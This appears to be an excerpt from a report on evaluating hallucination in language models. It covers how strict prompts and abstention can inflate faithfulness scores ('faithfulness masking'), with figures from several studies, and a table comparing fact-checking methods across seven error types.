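| Position of the facts | Prompt | Facts found | Inferences correct | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Standard | 100% | 90% | 40% |
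| Spread evenly | Strict | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Clustered in the middle (normal distribution) | Standard | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Clustered in the middle (normal distribution) | Strict | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Clustered in the middle (Lorentzian distribution) | Standard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Clustered in the middle (Lorentzian distribution) | Strict | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The rows with no correct answers look like the best results if you read only the last column. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". A model that answers "Not mentioned" to everything gets a perfect faithfulness score because it never invents anything.

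Each row comes from a single quiz, and each percentage is based on only ten questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The strict prompt also can't explain every zero, because the model found nothing for the Lorentzian distribution under the standard prompt either.

A larger test, with 100 quizzes per prompt, varied the length of the text and the position of the facts. The strict prompt raised ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness from 74.1% to 89.8% but lowered the share of facts it found from 96.4% to 90.3%. The same prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's faithfulness by 4.5 points and lowered its share of facts found by only 0.7 points. A strict prompt can therefore reduce invention in some models while barely reducing the share of facts they find, but the faithfulness score alone doesn't show that reduction.

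Newer models can also look reliable because they decline so many questions. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy on the questions it answered, at 54%, but it abstained on 63% of the questions that had a correct option. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested models on questions accompanied by misleading text. Telling the models to stay faithful to the context reduced misled answers, mainly because they abstained more often, and lowered accuracy when the right evidence was present. The paper recommends reporting the rates of correct answers, misled answers and abstentions together.

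### Methods and error types

The final table shows which of seven types of error each of five checking methods finds. Like *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), it distinguishes wrong details, which reliable evidence shows to be false, from invented details, which no reliable source can confirm or refute. An unsupported inference goes beyond the evidence, such as the claim that Velden disliked teaching when the document says only that she gave it up. An irrelevant truth is filler, such as a description of Utrecht's canals.

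The entries show the best each method can do, with a verifier that makes no mistakes and a search that finds whatever evidence exists. In addition to the checks in the atomic-fact columns, D-FActScore checks for mixed identities and DoveScore checks the order of events.

| Error | Atomic facts against a supplied document | Atomic facts against the current web | Whole sentences against a supplied document | Reference facts or a rubric | Expert with access to other sources |
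|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | Found, unless the document has the same error | Found | Found, unless the document has the same error | Found if the list covers it | Found |
| Invented detail | Found, but true additions fail too | Found, but true details missing from the web fail too | Found, but true additions fail too | Missed, unless the list anticipates it | Often found, but hard to disprove |
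| False link | Missed, unless the link is extracted as a claim | Missed, unless the link is extracted as a claim | Found | Found if the list covers it | Found |
| Omission | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found if the list includes the fact | Found if the task includes looking for gaps |
| Irrelevant truth | Rejected only if the document lacks it | Missed | Rejected only if the document lacks it | Missed, unless a criterion penalizes it | Found if the task includes judging relevance |
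| Outdated source | Missed | Found if the search returns current pages | Missed | Missed if the list is equally old | Found if the expert checks for changes |
| Unsupported inference | Found if extracted as a claim | Found if extracted as a claim | Found | Found if the list covers it | Found |
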